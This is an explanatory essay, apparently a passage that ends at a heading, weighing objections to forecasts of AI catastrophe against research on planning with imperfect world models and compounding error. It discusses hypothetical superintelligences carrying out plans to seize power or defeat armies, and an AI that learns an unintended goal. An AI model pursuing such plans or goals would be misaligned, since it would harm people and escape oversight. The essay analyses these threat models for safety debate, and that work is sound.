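# Planning with imperfect models, and predicting an AI more capable than its predictors

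## The two objections and the terms they use

Some AI researchers and writers forecast that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could do enormous harm, possibly killing everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case most bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two of the many objections to this forecast are about prediction. The first is that such an AI could not carry out large plans, because it could not simulate the world accurately enough to know where its actions would lead. The second is that people cannot forecast what an agent much more intelligent than themselves would do, so a forecast of harm has no basis. Both depend on how much of the future one must predict in detail to steer events or to forecast their outcome.

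### The first objection

In premise form:

1. To do large-scale harm by design, an AI would have to carry a plan through economies, armies, electorates or living organisms, and such a plan works only if the AI can accurately predict how those systems will respond.
2. No AI, however intelligent, can accurately predict how those systems will respond.
3. So no AI can carry out such a plan.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a recent version of this objection in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that AI may well surpass human intelligence, but he thinks the argument is weakest in the step from intelligence to power over the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the specific products of evolution. Lee uses this point against their claim that a superintelligence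 might "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week and design organisms to order. He adds that wars, elections and cultural change are "beyond the predictive power—and hence the control—of even the smartest humans". Smarter people think of better experiments, but somebody still has to run them, and that takes time. In an earlier Understanding AI essay, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he argued that simulation doesn't remove this limit, because building a realistic simulator requires real-world data.

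Lee's own conclusion is milder than line 3. He expects AI to help win battles and influence elections, and doubts only that it would bring anything close to unlimited power in either area.

Most of the technical dispute is about premise 1. It concerns which errors in a model spoil a plan, how fast errors build up as the plan gets longer, whether a planner tends to choose the actions its model is wrong about, and whether an agent can control a system whose behavior it can't predict. The disputes over premise 2 are about chaos and about facts that can't be learned by thinking alone.

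Even if both premises hold, a plan can do harm without reaching its goal. A failed invasion, for example, still kills people. A critic who argues that the damage would be small because the plan would fail needs a further premise, such as that it would fail early or that people would notice and stop it in time.

### The second objection

1. A forecast that a superintelligence will do harm requires a prediction of what it will do.
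2. A weaker mind cannot predict what a stronger mind will do.
3. So the forecast has no grounds.

The economist Tyler Cowen reaches this conclusion from history, without comparing minds. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use had much idea what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction.

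Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for premise 2 itself in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest. They start from the claim that no intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will come out, because the outcome depends on weighing the reasons, and there is no shortcut for that. If people had a procedure that could certify an AI as safe, it would have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn in advance what it was going to decide. That contradicts the starting claim, so they conclude that there can be no such procedure. They admit that the starting claim rests on intuition and that the argument rules out only predictions made with certainty. A person can, for example, be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without deliberating about it. Probabilistic forecasts therefore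 remain possible, although the two philosophers doubt that anyone has a reliable way to put error margins on them.

People who accept premise 2 disagree about how to respond to the ignorance. Cowen thinks society should "take the plunge". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system, and think their argument gives reason to consider catastrophe more likely. The blogger Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it will be fine". He imagines a starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Listing a hundred things the crew might want does not reduce the danger to 1%, because the items are neither equally likely nor equally specific. Past cases do not settle the question either, since by Alexander's rough count humanity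 has survived a hundred major inventions, but a more intelligent successor species has wiped out its predecessor about a dozen times.

Read strictly, line 3 rules out forecasts of safety as well as forecasts of harm. It also rules out the first objection, since "a superintelligence would fail at large plans" is a forecast about a stronger mind. A critic who wants to keep both objections has to weaken one of them. The obvious way to do that is to say that people cannot predict a superintelligence's particular actions but can predict some limits on its results, which already concedes part of Yudkowsky and Soares's reply.

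The company Mechanize makes a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It argues that the theory behind the forecast is untestable, and that millions of people use AI every day but rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. This complaint does not need premise 2. It treats the behaviour of present systems as evidence about future ones, which someone thoroughly agnostic about future systems could not do.

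The dispute over premise 1 is about whether a forecast requires knowing the AI's actions or only its goals and abilities. The dispute over premise 2 is about what "predict" covers and how well people have predicted the behaviour of AI systems so far.

### Planning with an old map

Suppose a driver has to cross a city to the airport, and her map is ten years out of date.

Her *world model* is whatever she uses to predict what would follow from her possible actions: the map, plus what she knows about traffic. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, stresses that a model captures selected properties for a purpose and need not reproduce every detail. The map is no worse for leaving out the trees and shop fronts, but it also shows a bridge that the city has since pulled down, and that error may matter a great deal. A *simulation* is a kind of world model that its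 users run forward as an experiment, such as traffic software that moves thousands of virtual cars through virtual streets. The survey *World Models* (2026) also distinguishes a world model from a perfect simulator, and says that a world model's quality depends partly on whether it supports useful planning. The first objection often appears as a claim about simulation, but it depends on the broader claim that an AI could have no adequate world model of any kind.

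The *planner* is the part of a system that compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and warns that confusing them hides the source of a failure. If the driver ends up at the missing bridge, her model was wrong. If she overlooks a quicker road that is on the map, her search was poor. If she sets out for the wrong terminal, her objective was wrong.

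A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation, such as "if the road is closed, take the next right". In Zhu's formal version, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given the agent's task and everything it has observed and done so far. A policy can come from a planner or from habit, as when a commuter follows a good one for years without comparing routes. The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead a planner looks, which for the driver could be as far as the next junction or the airport.

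In *open-loop* planning, the driver writes out a list of turns at home and follows it whatever she sees on the road. In *closed-loop* planning, she looks after each turn and plans again. The map and the planner are the same in both cases, but the missing bridge ends the open-loop trip and only delays the closed-loop driver by perhaps ten minutes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took this idea further in 1991, when he proposed that the world is its own best model and that an agent that keeps looking can do without an internal one. Looking helps only if the driver sees the mistake in time and can undo it, and a wrong turn onto a motorway is harder to undo than one into a side street.

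### A theorem that supports the first premise

Against Brooks, there is now a proof that some kinds of competence cannot do without a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, which the agent sees in full, and in which fixed probabilities govern what each action leads to. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, on every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover each transition probability *P*, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

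√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The method gives the agent goals that it can meet by reaching either of two incompatible sub-goals. Its first move shows which one it is more likely to reach, and enough such choices let us estimate the probability of an event in the environment. If an agent does at least half as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) on all goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1. If it does as well on all goals of up to 10,001 sub-goals, the maximum error falls to 0.01. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error shrank roughly as 1/√*n*, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends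 the result to environments the agent only partly observes and to less general agents.

This is the best formal support for premise 1. Richens and colleagues infer that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can feasibly learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to learn as it acts, at whatever speed the environment allows. Lee makes a similar point about experiments.

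How far the theorem applies to a single harmful plan is less clear. It covers agents that are competent across a whole range of goals (the proof needs only *n* well-chosen ones), and an agent with one plan might need to know much less. For agents that pursue only immediate results, Richens and colleagues prove that competence requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities. The model also consists of probabilities, so an agent that knows a coin lands heads half the time has, in this sense, a perfect model of the coin but still cannot predict the next toss. The model may miss rare events altogether. For the first agent above, the theorem permits an error of about 0.006 on an event of probability 0.001. Such events could determine whether a plan with many ways to go wrong succeeds.

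### Predicting details, predicting results, and control

The word "predict" has been used in several senses. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a friend who drives him to the airport. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any given junction, but he is confident enough that they will arrive to get into the car. He is predicting the result without predicting the details. Predicting a result is also different from causing it. The friend causes the arrival, and may not know the turns in advance either, since a closed road would change them. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot affect it.

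Each objection infers the lack of one of these abilities from the lack of another. Lee's "hence", in the phrase about predictive power and control, marks the inference that we cannot control a system if we cannot predict it, and premise 1 of the first objection depends on that inference being sound. The second objection infers that we cannot predict an AI's results if we cannot predict its actions. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that inference in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, whose moves are hard to predict even though it is easy to predict that it will beat a human. The LessWrong entry *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term for being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident about the result.

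The passenger is confident, however, because he knows where his friend wants to go. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point to object to replacing predictions of an AI's behaviour with knowledge of its goals. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth may have learned to prefer red ground, and may start painting the ground once it is outside with a pot of paint. They argue that one can find out which goal the robot has only if one can already predict what it will do.

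### What more knowledge would and would not remove

Premise 2 of the first objection also covers two kinds of uncertainty. The driver does not know whether the bridge is still standing, but she could find out from a newer map. She also does not know whether a cyclist will swerve in front of her forty minutes from now, and that may depend on so many small events that nobody could predict it from measurements made today. The first kind of uncertainty is called *reducible* and the second *irreducible*.

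The clearest cases of irreducible uncertainty come from chaotic systems, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments would extend such a limit somewhat, but physics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system such as a pinball machine, that uncertainty grows until it determines where the ball goes, and unlimited computing power would not help. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted even when its exact course cannot, although in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably.

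Thinking can remove some reducible uncertainty, but only observation can remove the rest. The rules of chess determine what follows from any sequence of moves, so a player can reduce uncertainty about what lies ahead on the board with more computation. Lee's example of uncertainty that requires observation is a Chinese plan to invade Taiwan, because nobody can work out from first principles how many troops the island has or where they are. A superintelligence would have its greatest advantage over people where computation is enough. Elsewhere it would still need observations, though it might choose better than people what to observe.

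When uncertainty can't be reduced, a planner can only allow for several outcomes. A driver who leaves for the airport half an hour early hasn't predicted the traffic any better, but she can be wrong about it and still catch her flight. Part of the dispute over premise 1 is how much slack of this kind a large and hostile plan could build in while people work against it.

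## Which errors in a model spoil a plan

The driver's old map probably has hundreds of mistakes besides the missing bridge, but hardly any could make her miss her flight. Counting them would be a poor way to predict whether she will reach the airport. A model's *decision-relevant error* is its error on the things that determine which action is best.

If only decision-relevant errors spoil plans, a planner needs to be right about some features of an economy, army or electorate but can be badly wrong about the rest. It may still be true that a large plan works only if the planner can accurately predict how these systems will respond, but anyone who claims this has to show that the features that matter are unpredictable, or that the planner cannot tell which ones they are.

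### Value equivalence

Researchers have made this idea exact in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The *value* of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. An agent that does not know the values can start with a guess and improve it by a *Bellman update*. For each state, it replaces the old guess with the reward it expects from the next step plus the guessed value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the outcomes they might have:

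new *v*(*s*) = E[ *r* + γ *v*(*s*′) ]

Here *s* is the current state, *r* the next reward, *s*′ the next state, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent repeats the update often enough, any starting guess converges to the true values for that policy.

Suppose the driver can take a tunnel or the ring road, and her reward is minus the minutes she spends (we leave out γ because the trip is short). The tunnel takes 5 minutes. Four times in five she comes out on a clear road with 10 minutes to go, and one time in five she comes out in a jam with 30 minutes to go. The update for "take the tunnel" is −5 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−30) = −19. The ring road takes 12 minutes and always leads to the clear road, so its update is −12 − 10 = −22, and the tunnel is better by three minutes on average.

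Now suppose she wrongly believes that the tunnel always comes out on a side street with 14 minutes to go, and that the jam never happens. Her update is −5 − 14 = −19, the same as before, so she still makes the right choice.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if both models produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. Each function gives every state a number as a guess at its value. The driver's model is value equivalent to the real city for her two policies and the function "minus the minutes remaining". It is no longer value equivalent if check-in closes in 25 minutes and she cares only about getting there in time. The real tunnel gives her an 80% chance of doing so, because a jam would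 stretch the trip to 35 minutes, while the ring road is certain to get her there in 22. Her model shows both routes as certain to get her there in time, so she may well take the wrong one.

In general, the more policies and functions a model must give correct updates for, the fewer wrong models are acceptable. Grimm and colleagues put a bound on how fast the choice narrows. In a world with 100 states and four actions, a model of what each action leads to has 39,600 numbers that can vary freely. If it must give correct updates for all four actions but only ten independent functions, up to 36,000 degrees of freedom remain. With 100 independent functions, none remain, and only the true model is acceptable. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents that are competent at many goals. It also means that a single plan leaves less room for a wrong model if it has many different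 sub-goals.

Training a model for general accuracy can even be counterproductive. The usual method is to choose the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, which spreads a limited model's capacity over all of those transitions. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than those trained in the usual way, especially when the researchers restricted the models most tightly.

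A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement. The model must still give the right long-run value for each policy, but individual steps can be wrong as long as the errors cancel. If the model gets the value right for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), the best policy according to the model is also the best in reality. In one of the paper's example models of a four-room grid, the agent moves diagonally, which the real grid does not allow, yet every policy has the same value in both.

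### Planning without the rules

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which the AI company DeepMind built and Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero had to learn its model from play, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero planned with a perfect simulator because its programmers had given it the rules of each game.

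MuZero uses three networks. The first turns what MuZero observes, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces the next hidden state and the reward for that step. The third estimates from a hidden state which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to go. To choose a move, MuZero searches through many possible continuations using only these hidden states. Training follows real games five steps at a time and corrects the networks when their predicted rewards, values or moves differ from what the game and the search produced. Training doesn't require the hidden state to match the board, or even to contain enough information to redraw it.

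In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero while doing less computation per position. During training, MuZero searched for about 0.1 seconds per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues then let the trained system search for up to 10 seconds and compared it with AlphaZero at the same thinking times. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero as the searches grew longer. If small errors in its learned model had accumulated, the extra time should have helped it less than it helped AlphaZero, which used the true rules.

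The Atari results were weaker. MuZero trained with 50 simulated continuations per move, and its scores improved slightly up to about 100, then levelled off, and fell a little with much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. MuZero also played well with only one simulation per move, so by the end of training much of its skill came from the moves it had learned to favor and did not depend on looking ahead.

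So a planner can reach superhuman strength without predicting what the world will look like. Go is an easy case for such a planner, though, because the whole position is visible, the rules never change, and chance plays no part. MuZero's model could not represent chance, and the original experiments did not include games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero also learned from an enormous amount of practice at the same task it would later perform. Even the version designed to need less data used 200 million frames of play for each Atari game.

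Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces its error about the long-run value of the policy it is currently following. But their guarantee of optimal planning requires the right value for every deterministic policy. They therefore had a version of MuZero store its past policies and learn to predict their values too, which slightly improved the median score across 57 Atari games. EfficientZero, also from 2021, used the same kind of value-based model to learn Atari games from limited data. A 2024 analysis found that MuZero's model is accurate for the kind of play it trained on but much less accurate for unfamiliar policies, which matters when a planner searches for unusual actions.

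Many other researchers have continued to train models to predict what comes next and to grade them on their accuracy. Two studies from 2026 tested how well those grades indicate a model's usefulness for planning.

### A world where half the facts don't matter

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a world so small that they could work out exactly which facts matter. The world is an 8-by-8 grid divided by a wall with one door. An agent starts at a random place on one side and has 60 steps to fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side. The best route takes 11 to 13 steps.

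Twelve numbers describe the state of this world, and six of them matter: two for the agent's position, two for the key's position, one for whether the agent is carrying the key and one for whether the door is open. The other six are distractions: a colour that stays fixed for the whole episode, a light that switches on and off at every step, and the positions of two objects that move at random. Wang and colleagues confirmed this division by solving the task exactly and measuring how much the best achievable value changed when they altered one number at a time. Altering any of the six distractions did not change that value.

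They then made 48 models by adding random noise to the predictions of the true rules, setting the amount separately for the relevant and the irrelevant numbers. They also trained seven neural networks on data from the grid, for 55 models in all. They used the same planner with all 48 noisy models. It tried all 256 sequences of four moves in the model, scored each end state, took the first move of the best sequence, and planned again from the real grid's new state. It scored end states with the exact values from the solved task, using only the six relevant numbers and rounding positions to the nearest cell.

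Total error is the squared error averaged over all twelve numbers and ten prediction steps. Decision-relevant error is the same average over only the six numbers that matter to the decision. Four of the noisy models show how much the two measures can differ.

| Where the noise is | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Episodes that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.020 | 0.000 | 97% |
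| Moderate, on distractions only | 0.151 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Heavy, on distractions only | 1.864 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Mostly on the relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The models in the second and fourth rows differ by 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success rate. The model in the third row has about twelve times the total error of the one in the fourth, yet planning with it works as well as planning with a perfect model.

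Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. A value of −1 would mean that models with less error always succeeded more often, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. Among the 48 noisy models alone, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98. Wang and colleagues also tried a measure close in spirit to value equivalence, the gap between the value of the predicted state and the value of the real one, and its correlation was also −0.98.

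Some of this follows from the design. The planner never reads the distractions, so errors about them cannot affect its choices, as Wang and colleagues prove. They acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant facts by definition. The experiment adds a measure of how poorly the standard score can track success when errors fall in different places. Among the seven trained networks, however, both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, whereas a useful measure would have a negative one. Seven models are too few to establish much.

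### Errors too small to change a choice

Even errors about the relevant numbers do no harm until they are large enough. With noise of 0.05 or 0.1 of a cell per step, the agent still reached the goal 97% of the time. Its success rate fell to 85% at 0.2, 46% at 0.3, and 37% at 0.35.

Rounding explains this, because a planner that rounds positions to the nearest cell gets the right cell as long as the predicted position is off by less than about half a cell. Over the four steps that the planner looks ahead, independent errors of 0.1 per step build up to a typical error of about 0.2, which rarely shifts the prediction into the next cell, while errors of 0.35 per step build up to about 0.7, which often does. The damage was greatest near the key, where neighbouring cells differ least in value and a small mistake can change which move looks best.

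Real decisions often have a similar tolerance. If a map misplaces a junction by twenty metres, a driver will still find her turn when the next junction is half a kilometre away, but she will take the wrong street when two side streets are fifteen metres apart. Whether a planner can use a rough model of an economy or an army therefore depends on how close together the good and bad options are.

### The same model, a different task

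Which errors matter also depends on what the agent is trying to do. Wang and colleagues gave the grid a second task, in which the fixed colour now shows which of two cells is the goal and which is a trap. They compared a model with noise in its colour predictions to one with equally strong noise in its predictions of the blinking light. The model with colour noise had slightly lower total error, 0.310 against 0.333.

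Both models reached the goal 97% of the time in the original task. In the new task, the light-noise model again reached it 97% of the time, but the colour-noise model dropped to 82%, going into the trap in 35 of 240 episodes and running out of time in another 8. Wang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the models' ranking. But the models were tied on the original task, so the only ranking reversed was the one that total error would have predicted.

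This limits what anyone can conclude from a model's success so far. An AI's model of financial markets might be good enough for trading but useless for predicting how regulators would react to a crash, and years of profitable trading might never reveal the gap.

### Errors that every option shares

If the driver's model adds ten minutes to every route, all its predictions are wrong, but she still picks the fastest road. A planner compares options, so an error that affects them all equally may do no harm. Min, Li and colleagues tested this idea in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), using models closer to those in current robotics research. These models compress each camera image into a list of numbers and predict how actions will change it. The planner then picks the actions whose predicted list is closest to the list for a goal image. The four simulated tasks were pushing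 a T-shaped block into place, moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm and moving a cube.

Min and colleagues put the simulator back into exactly the same state again and again and ran 300 different action sequences from it, so that they knew the real outcome of every option. They could then split each model's squared error exactly into two parts:

total error = (error in the average outcome) + (error in how each option differs from the average)

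They repeated this for four types of model on four tasks, from 256 new starting states per task. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the error in the average was larger than the error in the differences between options. To see which error mattered for decisions, they used the real outcomes to correct one at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of the options and the quality of the top 30 more than correcting only the average did, even though it left more total error.

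None of the 16 combinations clearly showed the opposite, but in the other ten at least one comparison was statistically unresolved. In a separate study with a fifth model, in which the researchers carried out the selected actions, correcting the average helped more on two tasks. A shared error can matter because these planners score an option by its squared distance from the goal. Shifting every prediction by the same amount can move some options closer to the goal and others farther away, depending on the direction.

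In the cube task, the obstacle was the planner's poor measure of success. Even when Min and colleagues replaced the predictions with the real outcomes, the planner's scores had almost no correlation with how close the cube had come to its target, so perfect predictions would not have helped.

The study also shows how training for low error can make a model worse for planning. If a model cannot reliably predict which direction an action will push things, it can reduce its squared error by predicting that the action will have little effect. After further training on the block-pushing task, the differences one model predicted between actions, 20 model steps ahead, shrank from 71% of their true size to 25%, and their direction did not clearly improve. In an extreme case, researchers removed the part of the training that keeps a model from describing every situation in nearly the same way. Its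 prediction error fell by a factor of about ten thousand because there was almost nothing left to predict, but its success fell on all four tasks.

This work has not yet produced a better planner. The corrections relied on the real future, which no agent knows. Min and colleagues therefore trained models with six different objectives, some meant to improve predictions of how actions differ, in 72 training runs. Some of these predictions improved, but when the models controlled the simulated robots, none of the new objectives tested gave a confirmed gain over ordinary training of the same length. On the reaching task, for example, one objective cut the error in the differences by about 8%, while the success rate changed by −2.3 points (uncertainty range −8.1 to +3.5).

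### How would the agent know what matters?

A critic can accept all of this and still defend the first objection, because the experimenters knew which facts were relevant, having designed the world or being able to replay it. An agent planning in an economy does not know beforehand which details will matter, and if it cannot find out, it has to model nearly everything correctly.

The gridworld results give this reply some support. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate which numbers mattered from exploratory data, without using the exact solution. Their method put 39 to 42% of the weight on distractions, and the resulting measure was no better than total error at predicting success. Adding a single distraction, the colour, to the correct list of relevant numbers weakened the correlation with success from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers did no harm, but only because the noisy models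 had similar errors on all six.

Giving the networks the correct list did not solve the problem either. A network trained with extra weight on the relevant numbers succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 75% for one that weighted all twelve equally. A network that gave the distractions no weight had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its predictions soon drifted into states unlike any it had trained on. Extra weight on two rare events, picking up the key and opening the door, helped most, raising success to 79%, although the difference from 75% is within the margin of error.

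Rare events are a problem because a model can get them wrong and still have a very low average error. Wang and colleagues trained another network only on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. Its average error was small for each of the twelve numbers. But when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for the "carrying" number, which should have gone to 1. The door needed at least 0.5 to open, so it stayed shut in every plan, and the agent never reached the goal.

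The same thing can happen with actions that nobody has tried. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained two kinds of small model of the block-pushing task. The first kind learned only from 206 recorded demonstrations, and the second also learned from simulated results of actions the demonstrators had not taken. On new recordings of demonstrators' actions, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with errors of 0.011 and 0.012. But a planner also has to judge actions that the demonstrators would have avoided. When the planner used the first kind of model, the block covered 43.8% of its target on average, compared with 78.4% for the second kind. A policy that copied the demonstrators achieved almost the same coverage as the better planner, 78.3%, but completed the task in only 23% of episodes, compared with the planner's 33%.

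MuZero is the main evidence on the other side. It learned which features of a Go position mattered from the results of games it played, without being given those features. Grimm and colleagues (2020) similarly suggest that the functions a model has to handle can emerge as an agent improves its values and its model together. Wang and colleagues' failed estimate shows only that one method did not work in a world where reward came solely at the goal. An agent can learn what is relevant if it can act, observe the results and try again many times.

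A plan to seize power or defeat an army offers few such repetitions, so the agent would have to learn elsewhere which facts matter. A human general does this by studying other wars and running exercises, so he knows before his first battle that bridges matter more than the colour of the roofs. A superintelligence would have far more of this background knowledge than any general. But none of these experiments tested whether such broad knowledge lets an agent pick out the relevant facts in a new situation, so they do not settle the critic's strongest point.

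Looking again after each step does not always expose the mistake either. The agent that had never learned about the key could see the real grid before every move, but it spent all 60 steps wandering near the wall. Because it never went to the key, it never saw anything that contradicted its model.

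## How errors grow with the length of a plan

A planner that looks twenty steps ahead has to predict each step after the first from its own prediction of the step before. If the driver's model puts her on the wrong street after two turns, every later prediction starts from the wrong place. Researchers call this growth of a model's mistakes *compounding error*. It gives the first objection a mathematical form. The objection is that any model of an economy or an army will be slightly wrong at each step, so a long enough plan will fail.

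### The simulation lemma

The standard result about compounding error is the *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy for *H* steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so it can earn at most *H*. Its model has the rewards right but is slightly wrong about which state comes next. The error is at most ε in *total variation*, meaning that the model's probability for any event one step ahead is within ε of the true probability.

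To see how far off the predicted total can be, picture two copies of the agent that start in the same state, one in the real world and one in the model. The two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can pair up the chance events in such a way that both copies move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − ε. After *t* steps, the probability that they have separated is at most *t*ε. They earn the same reward while they are together, and their rewards differ by at most 1 once they have separated. The first reward comes before anything could separate them, the second comes after one step, and the last comes after *H* − 1 steps. The error in the predicted total is therefore at most

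ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*H* − 1)) = ε*H*(*H* − 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01, the possible error is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for a 10-step plan, and 49.5 out of a possible 100 for a 100-step plan. Making the plan ten times longer makes the possible error 110 times larger.

For very long plans the formula gives impossible answers, because it adds up the chances of separating as if copies that have already separated could separate again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects this. The copies are still together after *t* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*t*, so the exact worst case is *H* − (1 − (1 − ε)^*H*)/ε.

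| Steps (ε = 0.01) | Simple bound | Exact worst case | Exact worst case as a share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 | 90% |

The example that reaches the worst case has only two states. In reality the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model includes a 1% chance per step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. Every error lowers the predicted reward, and the model allows no recovery. Errors do less damage in most real tasks. For example, a driver who misses a turn often rejoins her planned route a few streets later, and the mistake causes no further delay.

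The lemma also applies only to evaluating one policy. A planner compares many policies and may overrate the one it picks while underrating the best one, so Lobel and Parr's bound on the loss from planning with the wrong model is twice as large.

### Linear or quadratic growth

Luo and colleagues describe the growth as quadratic and say this is why researchers often run their learned models for fewer than 10 steps at a time. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as linear. Both descriptions fit the same formula. The total error grows with the square of *H*, but the reward at stake also grows with *H*, so the error as a share of that reward grows linearly. The simple bound on that share is ε(*H* − 1)/2, which for ε = 1% is 4.5% at 10 steps and 49.5% at 100. Jiang adds that linear growth is the best one can hope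 for in general, and that almost all methods that learn from single steps have it, including many that use no model.

Still, practitioners find that errors compound especially badly in learned models. Jiang attributes this to the usual training method, which reduces the squared distance between the predicted and the real next state but does not guarantee a small error in total variation. If a model predicts every image of a video game with one pixel slightly off, the squared error is tiny. But the model gives the real image a probability of zero, so its total-variation error is 1, the maximum, and the lemma gives no useful bound. The model then makes its next prediction from an image that the game could never produce, and it has had no training on such images. A small distance is enough, however, when similar states have similar values, as in many problems of steering or balancing a machine.

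One-step accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a model plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a small reproduction study, compared three trained versions of a world model on a task that required moving between two rooms. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst at planning for distant goals. Three versions are too few to explain why, and they also differed in how much of the recent past they took into account.

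A model trained on rewards alone, as in a simplified version of MuZero's method, can make errors about long plans that training is unlikely to reveal. Jiang gives the example of a game in which the player goes left or right a fixed number of times, say twenty. Only the last move counts: left earns a reward of 1 and right earns 0. A wrong model predicts every reward correctly, except that it predicts 100 for twenty rights in a row. Random play produces that sequence about once in a million games, so comparing predicted and real rewards would almost never reveal the mistake, and each extra move halves the chance of finding it. MuZero itself would probably find the mistake soon, because it learns from games in which it tries out its own plans.

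Another option is to train a model to predict many steps at once, so that it doesn't use its own predictions as input. Luo and colleagues note that this keeps errors from compounding within those steps, but that the longer prediction is harder to learn and may have a larger error.

### What looking again changes

If the driver plans in closed loop and looks only ten turns ahead, each forecast starts from her actual position. In the example above, no forecast is then off by more than 0.45 out of 10, however long the trip is.

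Many systems that plan with learned models work this way. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner for simulated control tasks starts again from a real observation at every step. When researchers varied how far ahead it looked, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's normal setting, and planning took three to five times as long.

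But looking corrects only the agent's beliefs about where it is, and its model can still be wrong about where its next action leads. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, analyzed an agent that sees the true state after every step but keeps planning with the same slightly wrong model. In the worst case, its loss per attempt still grows with the square of the number of steps, as it would if the agent had worked out a complete policy from that model in advance. The driver can know which street she is on and still head for the missing bridge. To gain more from looking than a correct starting point for her next plan, she has to cross the bridge off her map once she sees that it is gone.

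A planner that looks only ten steps ahead also needs to judge how good the tenth position is. The driver may know from experience that the ring road is usually a good place to be, without predicting the rest of the trip. Efroni and colleagues show that looking further ahead reduces the damage from errors in these judgments if the model is correct. If the errors are in the model, looking further ahead doesn't improve their guarantee.

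### Shorter plans for worse models

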